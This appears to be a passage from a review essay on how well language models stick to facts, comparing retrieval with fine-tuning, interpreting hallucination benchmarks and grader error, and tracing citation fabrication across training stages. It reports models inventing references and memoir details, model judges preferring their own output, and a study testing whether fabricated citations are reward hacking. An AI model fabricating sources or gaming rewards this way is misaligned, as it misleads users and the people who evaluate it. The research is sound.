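Checking whether a source supports a claim can't catch errors in the source itself. Joren and colleagues define sufficient context so that even a false passage can qualify, because a working system has no answer key to compare it with. HalluHard's checker would likewise accept a claim that accurately reports a mistaken paper. To catch such errors, a system needs to compare sources, look at their dates or, in law, check whether a later court has overruled the case. This is harder on the open web, where anyone can publish,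 than in a legal database.

### Fine-tuning or retrieval for new facts

Developers who want a model to answer from new information, such as a company's manuals, can train the model on the text or let it search the text. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) compared the two approaches by testing small open models on subjects that pretraining had probably covered and on recent events that it could not have covered. Retrieval consistently did better than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on many paraphrases of the same fact helped, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's results on biographies, but retrieval still did better.

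Their fine-tuning was continued next-token training on plain text, so the comparison doesn't cover every method. *FineTuneBench* tested five models using OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services. On questions that required the models to generalise from what they had been taught, average accuracy was 37% for new information and 19% for updates to something the models already knew, such as a revised medical guideline. The study measured only fine-tuning, but its results suggest that replacing a fact this way is harder than adding one. With retrieval, a developer can update a fact by replacing the document that contains it.

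Newer methods have narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and retrieval. *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024) uses a model with a document in its prompt as the teacher, and trains the same model without the document to match the teacher's probabilities when answering questions about the text. This outperformed ordinary SFT and, in some tests, retrieval. That may be because a retrieval system can fail to find the right passage, while a model that has absorbed the document doesn't have to search for it. Kaplan and colleagues used a related form of self-distillation to preserve old facts, but their teacher had not been trained on the new ones.

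Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the forgetting that Gekhman and colleagues measured or make invented minerals look real. These accuracy scores don't capture that advantage. Retrieval also largely avoids the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues found that models can reverse a statement when it is in the prompt, so a sentence about the firm's move to Turin can also answer a question about which firms are based there, if the search finds it.

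Fine-tuning still has the advantage when a fact matters but nobody asks about it. Slocum and colleagues' models used the false baking temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven. A model with a cookbook in its search index would get the temperature right only if something prompted it to look. To use a fact in this way, a model must either have it in its weights or be very good at noticing what it should check.

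### Having the text and reporting it faithfully

Retrieval provides strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce reliable answers even though its objective has no term for truth. The SimpleQA score rose from 55% to 95.1% when the same kind of model, still writing one token at a time, was given search results. Most of the errors it made without search must therefore have come from facts it lacked or couldn't recall, rather than from a general insensitivity to truth. Retrieval also lets readers open the source and check the claim, which they can't do with a fact stored in the weights. Trainers can use the same kind of check as a reward, as Chen, Asai and colleagues did.

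But a model can misreport the truth even when it is in the prompt. HalluHard is imperfect evidence for this because the models couldn't open some PDFs. Joren and colleagues provide better evidence, since they found errors even when the prompt contained sufficient passages, though a few of these errors were disagreements between the passage and the answer key. Newer models have the problem too. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored between 62% and 70% on the part of FACTS that tests whether answers keep to a supplied document.

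In the TruthRL experiments, supervised fine-tuning on correct answers slightly raised the share of wrong answers that Llama gave with documents in its prompt, even though fine-tuning might seem better suited to teaching a model to use the text it is given than to adding facts. Reinforcement learning with separate scores for errors and abstentions cut the share of wrong answers by about two-thirds.

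## What falling error rates in current systems do and do not show

Chat models released in late 2026 make far fewer factual errors than models did a year or two earlier. Better training may have tied them more closely to what they know, but an error rate also falls when a model answers less often, writes less or gets easier questions.

### A year on AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis launched the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. According to its *AA-Omniscience* page, a system built on a language model wrote the 6,000 questions, which cover six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a wrong answer cancels a right one and abstaining leaves the score unchanged.

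Only four of the first 40 models tested on Artificial Analysis's reliability benchmark scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13 points (The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*). A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The improvement is probably larger than the difference between these scores, because version 1.1 of the test, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the improvement, because across 86 models, scores on the published questions were on average 0.2 points lower than on the private ones.

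Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, an article on a trade site, attributes that figure to an update of the test on 7 November. At the start of the month, Artificial Analysis gave Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%. The lowest rate, 4%, belonged to a different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. These are percentages of the responses that were not fully correct, not of all questions. If $n$ is the net score and $h$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions, the share of questions answered correctly is

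$$c=\frac{n+h}{1+h}$$

For Carbon this is $0.65/1.11$, or about 59%, and wrong answers make up about 4.6% of all questions. The article may therefore have confused the two models or used a different denominator. The update could also have changed the figure, but a drop from 11% to 4.2% within a week would be surprising.

Argon was not among the top three on net score, so its score was at most 46. By the same formula, it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly, roughly ten percentage points fewer than Carbon. Its hallucination rate is low more because it declines to answer than because it knows the answers.

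### Equal accuracy, half the hallucination rate

The two measures can diverge widely, as they do for Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis reported almost the same accuracy for both models but net scores of 16 and 33. The other columns can be derived from those figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Hallucination rate |
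|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |

On this test, the newer model gave 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and only one fewer right answer. It had become much better at choosing when to answer, but it didn't recall more facts. Someone who saw only the hallucination rate might think that Google had corrected half of the model's false beliefs.

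As in the GPT-5 family on SimpleQA, a more accurate model can also have the higher hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 led version 1.1 on accuracy with 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got 22% wrong, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Carbon answered fewer questions, possibly because it had learned fewer facts, and its rate was 11%. Fable is still the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one.

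MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest hallucination rate on an earlier edition of the leaderboard, at 1% (Artificial Analysis). A model can reach that rate by declining nearly every question it can't answer, even if it can answer very few.

### When newer models made more errors

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both models hallucinated more than the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about public facts concerning people. The older model answered 47% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 16%. For o3, accuracy rose to 59%, but the hallucination rate also rose, to 33%. The smaller o4-mini had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48%.

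OpenAI expected a small model to have less knowledge. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so more right ones and more wrong ones, but said the cause needed more research. The numbers fit that explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Per hundred questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, a net increase of 12 right and 17 wrong. So o3 probably had more knowledge than o1 and was also more likely to guess. With one point deducted per error, o3 would have scored 26 and o1 31.

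OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) reported that the share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with browsing on. On SimpleQA without search, however, wrong answers fell only from 46% to 40% of questions, a relative drop of 13%, and accuracy rose from 54% to 55%. Both comparisons are between the same two models, so the size of the improvement depends on how hallucination is measured.

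OpenAI has since claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. To interpret that figure, readers need to know the older model's error rate and the length of both models' answers. Suppose the older model made 20 claims per answer and two were false. A new model that made 9.5 claims per answer, with the same 10% error rate, would make 52.5% fewer false claims without being any more reliable. The percentage alone can't rule this out, though there is no reason to assume it happened.

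Search and reasoning complicate such comparisons further, because both can raise accuracy without changing the weights. A company that releases a new model with a better search tool or a longer default reasoning time will report a lower error rate even if the new model's weights hold the same facts as the old one's.

### Invented references in the newest models

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested whether 50 widely cited findings about language models still held by rerunning the experiments on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. In one of the original studies, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some models still did.

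Queen and Zou fitted a trend line to each effect and called a finding expired if, by 30 September 2026, the line had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. By this standard, 22 of the findings had expired, 17 had weakened, eight persisted and three had become stronger. An effect can remain after the finding has expired. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the finding about references could expire while models still invented about one reference in nine. It could also expire while a few models had not improved.

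Hallucinations in niche subjects, invented software packages and the reversal curse had weakened but not disappeared. The contrast with references is roughly what we would expect from Kalai and Vempala's bound, since training text mentions most publications many times but many niche facts only once or not at all. But the study sorts models by release date and doesn't record what developers changed, so search tools, more cautious answers or training aimed at a well-known failure could each have contributed. The study is also a blog post that no journal has peer reviewed, as UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* points out.

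*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) includes some older models, and success in producing accurate references varied about tenfold across the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave references that could be traced to a real paper as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it named the correct authors less than half as often. The two models would score the same on a test that checks only whether a paper exists.

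### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA use hard questions, so a model that fails one may never have learned the answer. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, is closer to a test of whether models reliably use abilities they have. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary prompts with text and images, covering 20 basic capabilities. A model has to solve each task and slight variations of it every time.

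Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with every answer correct in 92.4% of the groups of related questions. When one success per question was enough, the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100%. The leading models can therefore solve nearly all of the tasks, but even the best one did not get every answer right in about one group in thirteen.

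The share of wrong answers may be well below one in thirteen, depending on how the errors are distributed among the groups. Suppose each group involved ten attempts. If every attempt independently had the same chance $p$ of success, then $p^{10}=0.924$, so $p$ is about 99.2% and fewer than one answer in a hundred is wrong. The errors would then be rare accidents that could happen anywhere. But if the model never failed on 92.4% of the groups and was right half the time on the rest, nearly 4% of its answers would be wrong, and the errors would come from a few specific weaknesses that a developer could look for.

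The gap between "at least once" and "every time" resembles the gap that Calderon and colleagues found between storing a fact and recalling it. Still, the exam is only indirect evidence about factual anchoring. One of its published examples asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that gets this wrong has probably misread the picture, and training on true statements would not fix that.

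### Errors in the graders

Automatic graders produce most published hallucination rates, and their mistakes can be as large as the differences between models. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) collected 40,840 citations from the answers of open models and looked them up in databases of papers and court cases. On a sample checked by hand, the lookup agreed with the human labels only 46% of the time. It couldn't tell an invented work from a real one missing from the databases, or judge whether a real work supported the claim it was cited for.

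Naboulsi therefore passed the citations that the databases had not confirmed to a language model with web search. The study at first accepted confirmed citations without further review, which also turned out to be a mistake. After the model rejudged 6,852 doubtful cases, the measured share of answers with a bad citation rose from 57.2% to 73.7% in one of the main conditions. When its searches worked poorly, the model tended to misclassify real works as fabricated. The hand-checked labels used to evaluate the graders came from a single person, so they are uncertain too.

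OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that its fact-checking grader agreed with people on 75% of claims, and that where they disagreed, the grader had often found errors that people missed. This is reassuring about the direction of the mistakes, but disagreement on a quarter of claims is still a lot. Having a company's models grade each other is also risky. Queen and Zou found that only three findings had become stronger, and one of them was the tendency of model judges to prefer their own output.

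Grader errors matter more as models improve. Imagine a grader that catches 90% of false claims but also marks 3% of true claims as false. If 20% of a model's claims are false, the grader reports

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.03=20.4\%$$

which is almost exactly right. If only 2% are false, it reports 4.7%, and most of the claims it marks as false are true. Halving the real rate again, to 1%, would lower the reported rate only to 3.9%. A developer could make a large improvement at this level and barely see it, or mistake a change in the grader for a change in the model.

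### From test questions to ordinary requests

"I don't know" is a fairly obvious possible answer to a factual question, but not to many ordinary requests. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) used records of a real person's life to check autobiographical scenes that a language model had written in 2025 about particular days in that life. The study then gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the original prompt, the example days and a quotation for each of 60 days. Both models' scenes failed the check on every day, as the 2025 scenes had.

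This is a harsh test, since the models had almost no information about the days they were asked to describe and could hardly have written accurate scenes. But they could have asked for facts or left gaps. A person who wants help with a memoir may not notice which details are made up. A model could do very well on AA-Omniscience by declining questions and still invent details freely when asked to write.

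Error rates also depend heavily on how a request is worded. Naboulsi gave the same questions to the same models with and without a request for at least two academic citations. In post-trained models (those trained further after pretraining), the request raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for an equally long answer without mentioning sources raised the share by 28.4 points less, so length wasn't the main cause. A benchmark without citation requests would miss most of this problem, and one that always includes them would exaggerate it for users who don't ask for sources.

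Harm also depends on how many people use a model and how carefully they check its output. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told UA.News that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 US court cases involving invented citations by June 2026, compared with about 200 a year earlier. These counts can rise while models improve, because they also reflect wider use and more thorough searching, so they are poor evidence about the newest models. Nor does a good score for the newest model reveal much about what people are currently submitting to courts and journals.

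### Which training stage deserves the credit

Developers seldom publish comparisons of the same model before and after each stage of training. When Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained more than Gemini 3 Pro, the cause may have been new examples of abstention in supervised fine-tuning, a penalty for errors in reinforcement learning, a different system prompt or something else, and readers cannot tell which from the scores. Even a detailed description of the fine-tuning data would not show what effect the data had, because later stages of training can strengthen, hide or undo that effect.

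Some developers of open models released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each training stage, so the stages can be compared. Naboulsi used three such series: the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, which start from Llama 3.1, and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Each model answered 900 questions under four prompts. The table gives simple averages over the three series.

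| Stage | Answers with at least one citation | Citations per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15% | 0.20 |
| After SFT | 61% | 0.85 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 80% | 1.36 |
| Final release | 80% | 1.37 |

The share of answers with a fabricated or misused citation rose steeply after supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off. On questions about real but obscure works, the statistical model's estimate was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for the final releases. At first sight, supervised fine-tuning seems to have caused most of the fabrication.

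In the table, OLMo 2's base model cited something in only 5.3% of its answers, so it had few opportunities to invent a reference. Naboulsi therefore treats the base models' low rates as partly a failure to follow instructions rather than a sign of caution. SFT seems to have taught the models to do what users asked, including supplying sources they couldn't recall. This fits the behavioural account of hallucination but doesn't establish it, because nobody varied how much of the training data the models already knew.

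Naboulsi investigated whether models fabricate citations because training rewards answers that look well supported. He or she registered a prediction that fabrication would rise fastest on obscure works, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since instruction-following alone could produce the same results, and that a proper test would have to change the reward during training.

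The same limitation applies to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). These models were fine-tuned on general instructions, not on answers selected to match what each model knew, so the results show what one common kind of SFT does, not the best that SFT could do. Isolating its effect would require training copies of one base model on fine-tuning sets that differ only in their factual answers, keeping every later stage the same, and comparing right answers, wrong answers and abstentions with search turned off. Becker and colleagues and TruthRL ran parts of that experiment on small models. Their results are better evidence about SFT than the much more impressive scores of the leading commercial systems.
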